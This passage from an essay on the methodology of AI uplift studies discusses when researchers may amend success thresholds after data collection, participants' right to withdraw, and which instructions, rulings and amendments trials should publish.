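| The interim target for the cloning task fell from 5 micrograms of DNA to 1 | Before anyone submitted a sample | The supplied kit had a limited capacity |
| The success threshold for the virus production task fell to a fifth of its original level | After the study, before the researchers knew who was in which group | Participants had received only small amounts of material |
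| A different statistical test replaced the planned one | Before the researchers knew who was in which group | There were too few successes for the planned test |

The first two changes are easy to defend because they came early, applied to everyone and fixed obstacles that had nothing to do with AI. The pipetting change also affected only who could continue, not the definition of success.

The change to the virus threshold is harder to defend, because the researchers lowered it after all of the work was over. People who know only the combined results can't tell which group a lower threshold will help, but they may well know that it will produce more successes. In the researchers' favor, they set the new threshold to match what their own staff could achieve, which is a reason others can check, and they published the old figure next to the new one. An ethics board also approved every amendment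 to the protocol, though such boards mainly protect participants and may not examine a threshold closely.

A change like this is defensible mostly because the people who made it couldn't see whom it would favor. They should also have a reason for it that they would have accepted if the results had looked different. Kelly and colleagues add the useful safeguard of reporting the results under both the original and the revised measure. The trial's headline figures use the revised virus threshold, so they don't show how many of the nine people who completed the core tasks would have met the original one.

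Changing what participants may do is more serious than changing how researchers score them. In the invented scores given at the start, uplift was 10 points when the control group could read search summaries and 25 when it couldn't. If the researchers ban the summaries halfway through, the study's average will be 17.5, which isn't the uplift under either rule. They should analyze the two periods separately, or keep the original rule and use the better one in the next study.

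### The right to leave

Research ethics rules protect a participant's right to withdraw, so no instruction can force anyone to continue. This limits several rules that experimenters would most like to have. "Keep talking for two hours" can define a completed game, but it can't force a Gatekeeper to stay. Experimenters can ask participants to finish every task they start, but they can't require it.

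Pay complicates the right to withdraw. Hong and colleagues told participants that they could withdraw without penalty and would still be paid for time already spent, but also offered a bonus for completing the protocol. These terms are compatible if the bonus is modest. If most of the money depended on finishing, participants could still leave, but they would have a strong financial reason to stay.

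Researchers should also record withdrawals separately from violations. Kelly and colleagues recommend a clear procedure for leaving, exit interviews, and a comparison of withdrawals between the groups. If many more people leave the control group, the ban itself may be the reason, and the researchers will want to know that before they recruit again.

### What to publish

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the updated general guideline for reporting randomized trials, and it has a companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. An uplift study with random assignment should follow the guideline, as Hong and colleagues say theirs does, but it probably isn't enough for participant rules. Kelly and colleagues reviewed earlier reporting frameworks, including CONSORT's 2010 version, and found no guidance on documenting the instructions that users of an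 AI system received. In their own guidelines, they ask researchers to share all study materials, including instructions, scoring criteria and AI prompts, and to explain any departure from the registered plan.

For participant rules, that means publishing at least the following:

- The exact text of every version of the instructions, with dates, and anything important that staff said aloud.
- The comprehension questions, and how many people answered each one correctly at the first attempt.
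- The adjudicator's rulings, and what the adjudicator knew about groups and scores.
- The number of accidents, violations and withdrawals in each group.
- Every amendment, with its reason and the results under both versions.

Hong and colleagues set a good example by giving a reason for each decision in their table of permitted websites and services, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

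Kelly and colleagues also grade openness on three levels. Disclosure means reporting that participants received instructions, sharing means posting the text where others can reuse it, and verification means that an independent party confirms the posted text is complete. For participant rules, most of the value comes from posting the text, which takes almost no effort.

Secrecy is sometimes justified. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were unlikely to be made public, for commercial or security reasons. But one practitioner complained that developers often don't even say in their published reports whether participants had a day or a week. Researchers can redact a hazardous laboratory task and still report how long participants had and whether they could use a search engine. They can withhold the list of loopholes from the pilot until the last participant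 has finished.
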